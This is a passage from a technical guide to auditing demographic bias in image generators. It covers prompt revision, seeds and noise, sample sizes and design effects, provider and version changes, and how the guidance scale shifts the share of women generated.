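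Prompt revision is a second obstacle, because a seed can't hold a picture constant if the revised prompt changes from one request to the next. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* lists prompt revision as on by default for all three Imagen 4 models. In the page's example, one request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes produces two revised prompts, one with a "finely tailored tuxedo" and the other with a "dapper suit".

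To repeat a picture exactly, an auditor has to set a seed and turn off both the watermark and the rewriter. Ordinary users get pictures with the rewriter on, so a run with these settings doesn't test the default product. Google warns that turning the rewriter off may reduce image quality and make pictures match the prompt less well. An auditor who wants both exact repeatability and a default comparison should therefore do a separate run for each and keep the results apart.

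The 30-word limit on returning revised prompts matters less, since most audit prompts are short. It would affect an auditor who used long, detailed descriptions to test whether a balanced result for "a lawyer" stays balanced when the prompt includes more detail. Google would still revise those prompts by default but wouldn't return the revised text.

### The same model through different routes

Whether an auditor can use Imagen's seed depends on how they access the model. Users can't turn off the watermark in Google's Cloud console, a website for running models by hand, or in the Gemini Developer API, the simpler of Google's two programming interfaces. Promptfoo's *google-imagen*, an example from a company that makes testing software, confirms that the simpler interface has no seed or watermark field, whereas Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, has both. Two auditors could therefore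 both have tested "Imagen 4, through Google" when only one of them could repeat a picture.

Resellers also change the controls and their defaults. By default, Google applies a stricter safety filter to Imagen 4 than Replicate does, because Replicate uses the most permissive level. ZenMux, another reseller, passes a seed to Imagen but doesn't list it among the models whose prompt enhancement a customer can control. If ZenMux leaves Google's prompt enhancement on, the seed won't make the images repeatable. ZenMux also lists options for showing only adults or no people, but omits the third option, all ages, so a customer can't explicitly request it.

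Generating images through a chat model changes the prompt as well as the controls. xAI explains that when a developer gives Grok the image tool, the language model determines when to call it, writes the image prompt and sets the aspect ratio. xAI recommends calling the image model directly for people who already have the exact prompt they want. Consumer apps usually show even less. Urman and colleagues note that revised prompts are visible through the APIs but not on the web interfaces, so someone auditing the web version, which most people use, can't read the text that produced the picture.

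Hosting can also change the output of an open model. An auditor who runs FLUX.1-dev locally in Diffusers gets every image the weights produce. In 2025, Black Forest Labs hosted the same model on its own servers and filtered both prompts and images. If a hosted run returns fewer people from some group than a local run does, possible causes include the filter and any difference in steps or guidance.

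Even a model's name can vary between routes. Scenario's *Google*, a reseller's November 2026 catalogue, uses "Nano Banana 2" for Gemini 3.1 Flash and also lists it as another name for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so an auditor should record the full technical identifier from the request. On OpenAI's chat-model route, the auditor has to save the request itself, because APIYI found in a test on 9 September 2026 that the reply included the revised prompt, size and quality but not the image model's name.

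### How xAI stopped showing revised prompts

xAI used to let callers see its revisions. A copy of the company's 2025 documentation, Apidog's *Image Generations*, explains that a chat model revises each prompt and that the result then goes to the image model. Programming code for xAI's interface, which Docs.rs, a documentation site for software developers, carried in early February 2026, still had a field for the revised text.

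Around March 2026, that field began returning only an empty string. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI in their audit of prompt revision but had to drop it, which left only systems from OpenAI and Google. xAI's *Release Notes* for that month list a text-to-speech service and batch processing for images but omit this change.

An empty revised-prompt field could mean that xAI stopped revising prompts or that it kept revising them and stopped showing the result. Urman and colleagues assume that revision continues. They may well be right, but the empty field isn't evidence either way. Heroku, a cloud host, always returns this field empty and includes it only to match OpenAI's response format.

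Before March, an auditor who found that 80% of the lawyers in Grok's images were men could have read the revised prompts and counted how many specified a man. If nearly all of them did, the reviser was the main cause, and if almost none did, the image model was. Now the auditor has only the 80% figure and indirect tests for revision, which need more images and give less certain answers. Anyone who saved xAI's revised prompts before the change has data that can no longer be collected.

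### Updates and retired versions

A provider can change what a request returns even if the caller sends the same text, as xAI did with picture quality in August 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to the company's documentation, recorded on 11 August that the new model grok-imagine-image-2.0 had a quality setting with two values, low and medium. The default was medium. Later that month xAI changed the default to "auto", which currently means low when generating a new picture. An auditor who left the setting out and ran half of an audit before the change and half after would have mixed two quality levels.

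A model's name can also keep working in requests after the model is retired. On 2 November 2026 xAI retired grok-imagine-image-quality but kept accepting requests for it. According to its release notes, xAI would use grok-imagine-image-2.0 at low quality for those requests, without changing the request or response format. An audit script written before the change would keep running and would attribute the new model's pictures to the old one.

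xAI announced both of these changes, so an auditor who read the release notes could have allowed for them. Changes that a provider doesn't announce are harder to deal with, and a dated version name gives some protection. OpenAI lists gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 and two versions of GPT Image 2.5 dated 2026-09-08, and these should refer to the same weights for as long as the company offers them. At the other extreme is "chatgpt-image-latest", whose name suggests that it will move to newer models. GPT Image 1.5, which Balestrio audited in January 2026, is still on OpenAI's list but without a date. Another researcher can repeat the audit but can't be sure of reaching the same version.

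A dated model name doesn't fully identify the system that produced an image. OpenAI could update its safety filters without changing the image model, and anyone who reaches the image model through a chat model has to keep track of both. Names can also be wrong. Adobe disclosed in its changelog that an upscaling model it had offered as the "creative upsampler" had always been the "precise upsampler".

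An auditor can use a control prompt to detect changes that the model's name doesn't reveal, sending it with the same settings at regular intervals and comparing the results. If the service has a working seed, a single picture may be enough, since any visible difference means something has changed. Without a seed, the auditor has to compare group shares. If 30% of 200 pictures show women in the first month and nothing changes, the share in a second batch of 200 should fall within about nine percentage points of the first 95% of the time. At xAI's price of four cents per image, each batch costs $8.

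The control prompt should produce a share of women well away from 0% and 100%. Balestrio's "a human being" would be a poor choice for GPT Image 1.5, because it produced almost no women and the auditor couldn't detect a further fall. "Someone" produced a mix of women and men, so its share could rise or fall. The auditor can't tell from a changed share alone whether the provider altered the weights, the reviser or the filter, though saved revised prompts can help narrow it down. An unchanged share for one prompt doesn't rule out changes for others.

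Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an audit of it. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026 and shut down its first GPT Image model on 23 October. Google changed its plans for Imagen while auditors were still using it. An earlier version of Firebase's notice listed the shutdown date as 24 June 2026 and offered Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as a replacement for Imagen 4 Fast. The later version moved the shutdown to 17 August at the earliest.

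Saved material can partly make up for this. OpenAI advises developers moving to a new model to keep a baseline of prompts and outputs, and to compare against the saved outputs if the old model has shut down. Urman and colleagues published the revised prompts they collected, including those from DALL·E 3, so other researchers can still study how that service rewrote text. They didn't publish the pictures, to avoid spreading stereotyped images, so others can't relabel the people in them with a better classifier unless the researchers share the pictures privately.

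## Choosing seeds and the number of images

After recording every setting, an auditor still has to choose which seeds to run and how many images to make. These choices affect each other because 1,000 images from ten seeds can provide much less information than 1,000 images from 1,000 seeds.

### From a seed to an array of noise

A seed sets the starting point of a random number generator, which is a deterministic program, so the same seed always gives the same stream of numbers. The image software converts the stream into values from a normal distribution and fills an array with them in order. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 2.0 starts from four layers of 64 by 64 values, or 16,384 numbers. Seeds 42 and 43 produce noise that is no more alike than the noise from seeds 42 and 90,000, so an auditor who needs 1,000 seeds can use 0 to 999.

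*TISC* (2026) describes a system for sending pictures as text. The sender tries several noise arrays, finds the one from which a diffusion model best reconstructs the original picture, and sends a description with that array's seed rather than the array itself. The receiver rebuilds the array from the seed, which works only if both ends use the same generator and array shape.

Two different image models often don't meet that condition. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large starts a 1024 by 1024 pixel image from 16 layers of 128 by 128 values, or 262,144 numbers. Even if both models used the same stream of random numbers, the values would land in different places. The 65th number would start the second row of the smaller array but fall in the middle of the first row of the larger one. The streams may also differ, as they do between a CPU and a GPU. An auditor who runs both models with seed 42 therefore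 hasn't matched their starting values.

Some models do take noise arrays of the same shape, so they can start from identical noise. Their weights still turn that noise into different pictures, and seed 42 may give a woman in one model and a man in another. Sharing seeds makes more sense when the models share their weights. For example, Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, which changes the guidance calculation to make group shares more even but leaves the underlying model unchanged.

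Changing the resolution changes the array of initial noise, even within one model, so the same seed produces different noise at 512 by 512 pixels than at 1024 by 1024.

### How much the starting noise determines

If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise determines whether a given prompt and settings produce a woman or a man. The choice of seeds depends on whether noise that produces a woman for one prompt or setting tends to produce a woman for others.

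*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024), the best-known study of seeds, examined how they affect a picture's appearance and layout but didn't measure bias. The researchers generated about 46 million pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, a distilled model that works in one step, using the same 1,024 seeds for each of 22,512 prompts. A classifier trained to identify the seed from a picture was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures, borders or large white skies whatever the prompt. Seeds also affected where the main object appeared, how large it was and how far away it looked.

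These effects could influence an audit even though the researchers didn't look at gender or skin tone. A face detector is more likely to miss a person who appears small and far away, and greyscale makes skin tone hard to judge. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) considered classifying skin tone in *Bias at the End of the Score* but found the estimates very sensitive to lighting and shading.

*From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gender. The researchers generated 170,000 faces with a small diffusion model trained on photos of celebrities, and used a classifier to label each face. They then trained another network to predict the label from the starting noise alone. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, it predicted gender correctly 58.9% of the time. When the researchers added fresh noise to finished faces and used that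 noise instead, the same kind of network was correct only 51% to 52% of the time. The starting noise therefore did contain some information about gender, but the signal was weak.

The trace was much stronger in some faces than in others. Chen and colleagues tested seven attributes, including gender and smiling, and sorted the faces by how confident the labelling classifier was. The network predicted the attributes from noise with 74% to 89% accuracy for the fifth of faces labelled most confidently, but did no better than guessing for the fifth labelled least confidently.

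The sampler added no randomness of its own, so the noise determined every face completely. The 58.9% figure measures only how well a network could predict the result without running the model, so it doesn't show that the noise had little effect. A bigger limitation is that this model took no text prompt and generated faces of just 64 by 64 pixels. Skin tone wasn't among the seven attributes.

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an ordinary audit. They searched for noise that would make one-step text-to-image models generate, for example, a Black woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. The search often worked, which shows that changing only the noise can change the perceived race and gender. It sometimes failed, particularly for combinations of group and occupation that the models rarely generated. Noise found this way isn't typical of what a random seed gives, so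 the experiment doesn't show how often random seeds would produce such changes.

In the same study, the researchers adjusted the noise to raise the score from a reward model, a network trained to rate pictures. Of the people whom the labelling method had not classed as white, it then classed 36%, 76% or 89% as white, depending on which of three reward models the researchers used. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep seeds that give ugly pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest drawing only from 65 "golden" seeds that gave good pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but an audit that did so could get at most 65 different pictures per prompt, and the selection might favour one group.

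Researchers also disagree about when gender is settled during generation. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) found that, in one FLUX.1 image, gender emerged at step 7 and little changed after step 20. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) could predict attributes such as gender from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 clearly better than chance only from about step 15. *LightFair* (2025) places gender later still, after the general idea of a doctor has taken shape. These results may all be right, because the first study tracks changes in the direction in which the image is developing, the second reads the network's internal values and the third looks at what is visible.

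If gender is determined late in denoising, a change of settings can more easily alter the gender that the starting noise would otherwise have produced. None of these studies measured how often the same seed gives the same gender across prompts or settings in a text-to-image model. An auditor therefore has to assume a correlation between images that share a seed when planning, and measure it afterwards.

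### Reusing seeds across settings

An auditor can usually compare two settings of one model more precisely by using the same seeds for both. Rahman and colleagues did this for guidance scales, with 1,000 seeds per prompt at each scale they used for training. They also reused any random numbers that the sampler added during sampling.

A figure in *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares faces generated with and without guidance toward equal shares of women and men. The images in each column start from the same noise. The original model produces six women, and adding guidance changes three of them to men. If the second row used new noise, a reader couldn't tell which changes came from the guidance and which from the noise.

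The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the two outcomes for the same seed, where each outcome is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women at the two settings and n is the number of seeds, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))] / n )

With both shares near 50% and 100 images per setting, separate sets of seeds give a correlation of ρ = 0 and a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. If shared seeds give an assumed correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 4.5 points. Reaching that with separate seeds would take 250 images per setting.

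Once the images exist, the auditor doesn't need to assume anything and can count how many seeds changed. Here is an invented result for 100 seeds:

| | Woman at setting B | Man at setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman at setting A | 40 | 4 |
| Man at setting A | 16 | 40 |

Setting A gives 44 women and setting B gives 56, a difference of 12 points. The gender shown changed for 20 seeds, so the standard error of the difference is √(20 − 12²/100) / 100, or 4.3 points. The 95% interval is 12 points plus or minus 8.4, which excludes zero. If the auditor had used separate seeds for each setting and got the same two shares, the interval would have been plus or minus 13.8 points, and the difference could have been due to chance.

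Pairing doesn't make either share more precise on its own. With 100 images, 44% is still uncertain by about ten points either way. Pairing also doesn't help if the new setting scrambles the outcomes so much that ρ is close to zero. How much a setting changes the outcome probably varies by seed. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises give pictures that fit the prompt even at a low guidance scale, while others drift away from it even at a high one.

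If a face detector rejects the picture at setting B, the auditor has to exclude the whole pair from the paired calculation and should report how many pairs were excluded for this reason at each setting.

The safest approach is to give every picture its own seed. Researchers sometimes use "seed" for the number that starts a whole run, as d'Audiffret and colleagues do when they describe 10,000 generated faces as coming from one seed. The faces still differ because the random number generator produces new noise for each one. But if the run crashes halfway or the batch size changes, it may be hard to work out which noise belonged to which picture.

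*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) relies on seeds keeping at least some of their tendencies when the settings change. The method generates a preview of each seed with fewer steps, ranks the previews by how male or female they look, and steers half of the seeds toward each gender. An auditor can also use previews, running 50 seeds at both the preview and full step counts to estimate ρ before the full audit. Using the previews to choose which seeds to keep would bias the sample.

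### Reusing seeds across prompts

Reusing seeds across prompts usually makes the images less independent of one another. Suppose an auditor runs the same ten seeds on 100 occupations and gets 1,000 images. If seed 7 tends to produce men, the auditor may count that one chance effect of the starting noise up to 100 times, once for each occupation.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They correct for it with the design effect:

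design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρₛ

Here m is the number of images per seed, and ρₛ is the correlation between images that share a seed, after allowing for differences between prompts. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent images would be equally informative. With 100 images per seed and an assumed correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 1,000 images are equivalent to about 168 independent ones. If women make up 30% of the people in the images, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 1,000 independent images.

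Solving this requires more seeds rather than more prompts. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size never exceeds 10 / 0.05, or 200, even with a million prompts. At the same correlation, 1,000 images made from 100 seeds with ten prompts each have an effective sample size of about 690, and 1,000 images made from different seeds have the full 1,000.

The true correlation for gender might be well below 0.05. Xu and colleagues found that seeds leave recognisable traces across prompts, but a seed that tends to produce greyscale images or wide borders needn't also tend to produce men. An auditor can check by calculating each seed's share of women across the 100 prompts. If the overall share is 50% for every prompt, the standard deviation of these shares should be about five percentage points if seeds have no effect, and about 12 if the correlation is 0.05. Ten seeds are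 too few to estimate this spread well, which is another reason to use more.

A sensible plan is to give each prompt its own block of seeds and reuse that block at every setting. For example, the lawyer prompt might use seeds 0 to 99 and the nurse prompt seeds 100 to 199, at guidance scales of both 3 and 7. Reusing the blocks keeps the comparisons between settings paired, and giving each prompt a separate block avoids repeating one seed's quirks across occupations.

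If the sampler and software reproduce images exactly, repeating a seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same image. Counting that image twice makes the audit look larger without adding any information.

### How many images are enough

For independent images, the usual 95% margin of error for a group share p is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a share of 30%, 100 images give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true share could easily be 21% or 39%. Reducing the margin to three points takes nine times as many images. The table shows how many independent images an auditor needs for one prompt at one setting.

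| Group share | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
| 30% | 323 | 897 | 8,068 |
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |

The earlier audits that Mucher and colleagues tabulated used a median of 50 images per prompt. With 50 images, a measured share of 30% has a margin of error of 12.7 percentage points. That many images is enough to show that nearly every generated surgeon is a man, but too few to rank two models that differ by five points.

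Comparing two systems takes more images than measuring one. If the two systems' true shares are 30% and 40%, an auditor needs about 350 independent images from each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For shares of 30% and 35%, the number rises to almost 1,400. An auditor who tests 100 occupations can expect about five of the 95% intervals to miss the true share by chance.

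The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. Vandewiele and colleagues found that HiDream-I1-dev, an open model, drew no male nurses and no female surgeons, whatever word they added to the prompt. Putting p = 0 into the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor could be certain that the model never draws a male nurse. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

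If none of 100 pictures shows a man, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. If 30 of the 100 show women, it runs from 21.9% to 39.6%, almost the same as the simple formula gives, so an auditor can use Wilson's throughout. If a model draws a group only 1% of the time, an auditor needs about 300 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing that group at least once.

Splitting the results into subgroups quickly reduces the number of images in each. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the prompts that produced the most women in Gemini's pictures also produced darker average skin tones, possibly in part because of how the service renders make-up. A fair comparison of skin tone between services would therefore look at women and men separately. But only about three of GPT Image 1.5's 400 pictures for the prompt "a human being" showed women, far too few to draw conclusions about their skin tone.

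Small samples also exaggerate the setting range, because the highest and lowest shares are partly due to chance. Suppose an auditor tries ten settings with 100 separate seeds each, and the true share is 30% at all of them. The measured range will still average about 14 points, or about 4.5 points with 1,000 images per setting. Sharing seeds across settings also reduces this error. With 100 images per setting and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the average range falls from 14 points to about nine.

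### When a service offers no seed

If a service doesn't accept a seed, or accepts one and ignores it, an auditor can't pair images by seed and has to generate more images to compensate. Separate requests normally get fresh randomness, so 900 requests should give close to 900 independent images, which cost $36 at four cents each.

Pictures from one request may share a revised prompt, which would make them less independent than they look, so it is better to ask for one at a time, in a new conversation if the request goes through a chat model. The auditor should also check for identical pictures, which would suggest that the service is reusing a stored result or a fixed seed. Comparing pixels is more reliable than comparing files, since two copies of a picture can have different metadata.

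Spreading the requests over several days matters because a provider can change the service without notice. The design effect applies again, with days in place of seeds. Suppose images from the same day have a correlation of 0.02. Then 900 images from one day provide about as much evidence about the service over a month as 47 independent images. Spreading the 900 evenly over nine days raises that number to about 300, and over 30 days to about 570. If the aim is only to describe the service on one day, 900 images from that day are fine.

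The order of the requests also matters. If an auditor sends all the lawyer prompts on Monday and all the nurse prompts on Tuesday, the effect of a model update on Monday night will look like a difference between occupations. Mixing the prompts in random order each day prevents this. When the audit covers two services, the auditor should send requests to both over the same hours.

Nobody can regenerate these pictures, so researchers need a log in place of the list of seeds they would keep for an open model. For every request, the log should contain the time, the exact text and settings, the model name, any request number and revised prompt that the service returns, and the original image file. It should also include refusals and errors, which would be hidden if a script silently retried until it got a picture.

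To compare the service with an open model, the auditor can generate the same number of images from the open model, using a different seed for each. If both shares are near 30% and the auditor collects 900 independent images from each system, the margin of error on the difference between the shares is about 4.2 points. Any correlation between the service's images from the same day widens this margin.

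## Handling the guidance scale

That margin accounts only for chance. If the open model ran at a guidance scale of 7 and the service at some lower, unknown value, the difference in settings may have caused the gap, and collecting more images would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

### The formula

Guidance needs two noise predictions for the half-finished picture xₜ, one with the prompt, y, and one with an empty or "null" prompt, ∅. A single network can make both because developers remove the caption from some training pictures at random, a method that Ho and Salimans described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The sampler then combines the two predictions:

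ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the null predictions cancel, leaving the network's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Ho and Salimans called the method classifier-free guidance because, unlike an older method, it doesn't need a separately trained classifier to push pictures toward the prompt.

### Why guidance changes the group share

A network that can predict the noise in a picture has also learned which changes would make the picture more probable. In symbols, ε(xₜ) is roughly −σₜ∇log p(xₜ), where σₜ is the amount of noise and ∇log p is the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. Substituting this into the guidance formula and dropping the factor −σₜ gives the direction in which the sampler moves:

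∇log p(x) + w · [∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, p(x|y)/p(x) equals p(y|x)/p(y). Since p(y) is the same for every picture, the bracket is simply ∇log p(y|x). The sampler is therefore aiming for pictures that are probable under this target:

target ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w

Here p(x) is how probable a picture is without a prompt, and p(y|x) is how probable the prompt is given the picture. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the same target as p(x|y) · [p(x|y)/p(x)]^(w − 1). Setting w = 1 therefore leaves the model's own distribution, p(x|y), unchanged, and each unit increase in w multiplies it by the ratio p(x|y)/p(x) again.

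Suppose half of the people a model generates without a prompt are women, and the prompt "a photo of a lawyer" is 1.5 times as likely given a picture of a man as given a picture of a woman. At guidance scale w, the odds that the model generates a man for this prompt are then 1.5^w to 1.

| Guidance scale (w) | Odds of a man | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 16.5% |
| 7 | 17.1 to 1 | 5.5% |

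All three rows use the same model weights, but an auditor would report a modest skew at w = 1 and almost no female lawyers at w = 7.

The example assumes that the prompt fits all men equally well and all women equally well. Real pictures vary, and the general formula in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of p(y|x)^w within each group. Suppose the prompt is 1.6 times as likely for half of the women as for the men, and 0.4 times as likely for the other half, so that the averages for men and women are equal. Women make up 50% of the target at w = 1 but 77% at w = 4, because a higher power gives more weight to the pictures that fit best. Guidance can therefore skew a split that was even without it. Kim and colleagues prove that the target keeps its group shares at every scale if p(y|x) has the same distribution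 in each group, which is a much stricter condition than equal averages.

### Why real pictures only roughly follow the formula

Guidance applies the formula separately at each noise level. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proofs that this doesn't sample exactly from the target distribution. The main reason is that adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first and then adding noise.

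The result also depends on the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, compared DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, with DDIM, which in its usual form adds none. Under guidance, the two give different distributions, and neither matches the target. Ho and Salimans point out a further problem, that a neural network's predictions need not be the gradient of any probability.

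Pfrommer and colleagues also measured the effect of guidance in a large open model, FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two variants at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They then raised the guidance scale, reusing the same 512 starting noises. One variant became more common, but the other still appeared even at high scales. In the lawyer example, by contrast, the target share of women falls toward zero as w grows. They didn't test gender, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests reading the 5.5% in the table as showing the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

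### The same strength under two numbers

Ho and Salimans wrote the formula differently, as (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, y) − w · ε(xₜ, ∅). Their w is one less than the scale in the version above, so no added guidance is 0 instead of 1. A value of 6.5 in a paper that uses their convention is the same strength as 7.5 in a library that uses the other.

*Guiders*, a page in Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation, gives both formulas. The library defaults to the one in which a scale of 1 means no added guidance, and sets the scale to 7.5. A switch selects the other formula. An auditor who turned on the switch but kept the scale at 7.5 would get guidance equivalent to 8.5 under the default formula.

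Diffusers also uses both conventions even when the user changes no settings. Its code for Z-Image, an open model, uses the convention in which 0 means no guidance. Diffusers' *Fix wrong `do_classifier_free_guidance` threshold in ZImagePipeline* corrects that code, which had turned guidance on only for values above 1. Before the correction, a request for 1.0 produced no guidance, and afterwards it produced what this section calls w = 2. In the lawyer example, that change alone would lower the share of women from 40% to 31%. The model card, Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image*, recommends 3.0 to 5.0, which means w = 4 to w = 6 here.

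Other options also change the effect of a given guidance scale. In Diffusers, users can apply guidance during only part of the denoising or rescale its result to prevent overexposure. By default, ordinary guidance runs through all the steps, while the CFG-Zero* variant has the same default scale of 7.5 but stops after the first fifth of them. Two auditors could therefore both report "guidance 7.5, default settings" after applying guidance for very different shares of the steps.

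Even with the same formula and options, the same guidance scale can have a stronger effect in one model than in another. The scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions, and the size of that difference depends on how the model was trained. Kim and colleagues list defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 default is well above the range they tested for FLUX.2.

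Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran four generations of Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 7.5, with 30 steps and the same 20 seeds, and generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. Men made up 77.0% of the people from version 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from version 3 Medium. They describe this as a controlled comparison of the generations. The guidance scale was the same for all four, but SDXL had the highest share of men at 7.5 and may not at 4. Still, 7.5 is close to the usual default for at least versions 1.5 and 3 Medium, so the comparison between those two resembles what users would have got. They also compared the four models with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, whose API offered no guidance scale to match.

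### Guidance built into distilled models

Guidance takes two network passes per step, which roughly doubles the computing time. To avoid this, developers can train a second network to imitate the first network's guided prediction in a single pass. Some of these distilled models imitate one fixed guidance strength. Others, such as FLUX.1-dev, take the strength as an input, so the user still sets a number, but the model doesn't apply the formula above.

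This makes a setting of 0 easy to misread. Sample code in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* runs Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of Z-Image, with a guidance scale of 0.0. At that setting the software adds no guidance, but the weights may already contain the effect of guidance from training. Tongyi-MAI rates Z-Image's diversity as high and Z-Image-Turbo's as low. The lower diversity could come from built-in guidance or from other parts of the fast version's training, and an auditor who has only the fast version can't tell which.

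The best way for an auditor to learn how guidance affects such a model is to run the version it was distilled from, if that is public. Otherwise, the auditor should treat the distilled model as a product with a fixed setting and report "guidance built in" rather than "no guidance". Girrbach and colleagues' setting of 0.0 for Flux Schnell should also be read as "guidance built in", so it isn't equivalent to running an ordinary model at w = 1.

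### How much the share moves in practice

Kim and colleagues provide the most thorough measurements of the effect on gender. They divide a model's total bias at scale w into two parts. If Q(w) is the group share at scale w, T is the reference share and w₀ is a chosen reference scale, then:

Q(w) − T = [Q(w) − Q(w₀)] + [Q(w₀) − T]

They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. For an ordinary model they set w₀ = 1. In the lawyer example with a 50% reference, the total bias at w = 7 is −44.5 percentage points, of which −34.5 points are guidance bias and −10 points are model bias.

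Guidance bias also depends on the model, despite what the names might suggest. The ratio of 1.5 in the example comes from the weights, and guidance only raises it to a power. The split is still useful because it separates the skew a user could change by adjusting the guidance scale from the skew that would remain.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.2 klein 9B Base, which is undistilled. The prompt was "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by one of 33 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 100 images at each of five guidance scales and repeated this with three seeds. Each seed started a whole run, so each share is based on up to 300 images. A detector checked that each image showed a person, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, assigned a gender. They discarded images for which CLIP was less than 70% confident, which could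 affect the results if low guidance produces more ambiguous faces.

On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across guidance scales averaged 15.9 percentage points over all occupations. Two auditors who tested the same occupation at different scales could easily get results ten points apart.

Their method for reducing this, StayFair, changes only the null prompt. It shifts the numbers that represent the empty prompt toward "male" or "female", by an amount chosen for each prompt so that the share of women is about the same at the lowest and highest scales. On FLUX.2, this cut the average range to 8.4 points, while the score for how well pictures matched their prompts barely changed (from 28.18 to 28.17). The next table shows the largest deviation from 50% women at any of the five scales, averaged over the occupations.

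| Model | Scales tested | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B Base | 1.0 to 5.0 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

Even after the correction, all three models are far from an even split, because StayFair leaves model bias alone.

Some of the remaining 8.4-point range on FLUX.2 is probably chance. If the true share of women were 20% at all five scales, the range would still average about nine points with 100 images per scale and separate seeds, or about six with shared seeds and a correlation of 0.6. Kim and colleagues seem to have calculated the range separately for each run of 100 images, since they report its standard deviation over the three runs. If so, StayFair may have removed more of the real effect than the drop from 15.9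 to 8.4 suggests.

The improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be smaller because its sweep started at 2.5, which could miss most of the effect of guidance. To examine low scales, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where digits represented occupations and colours represented gender. The share of red in the training pictures ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the generated shares were within about two percentage points of the training shares. They moved further away as the scale rose, and about two thirds of that movement happened between the two lowest scales.

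The same experiment used two classifiers to guide one diffusion model. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on digits with the colour shares reversed. The colour shares in the generated digits moved in opposite directions under the two classifiers. Because the diffusion model was the same, this is good evidence that the classifier caused the shift.

Race was less predictable than gender. On Stable Diffusion 3, with four racial groups, the average range was 20.2 points with ordinary guidance and 16.0 with StayFair. As guidance increased, the largest group's share grew for "author" but shrank for "singer" and "scientist", while for "photographer" the shares of two groups grew.

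### Models debiased at one scale

Developers who try to reduce bias usually train and test at a single guidance scale. Kim and colleagues took two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at a scale of 7.5 and ran them at scales from 2.5 to 12.5. The share of women varied by an average of 13.2 points in the version debiased with Unified Concept Editing, which edits the layers that connect text to image, and by 19.3 points in the version debiased with fine-tuning. StayFair reduced these ranges to 7.6 and 9.4 points.

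An alternative is to debias at many scales. Fine-tuning the model at randomly chosen scales reduced the range from 19.3 to 12.0 points but raised the average bias from 14.1 to 16.5. The same approach did not help concept editing. Training a separate model for each scale was even worse for concept editing, with a range of 30.6 points, because the models erred in different directions.

A developer's statement that a model is balanced may therefore be true only near the guidance scale the developer used for testing. An auditor checking the model should include that scale, because a poor result at a different scale doesn't contradict the developer's figure. The auditor should also test at least one lower and one higher value.

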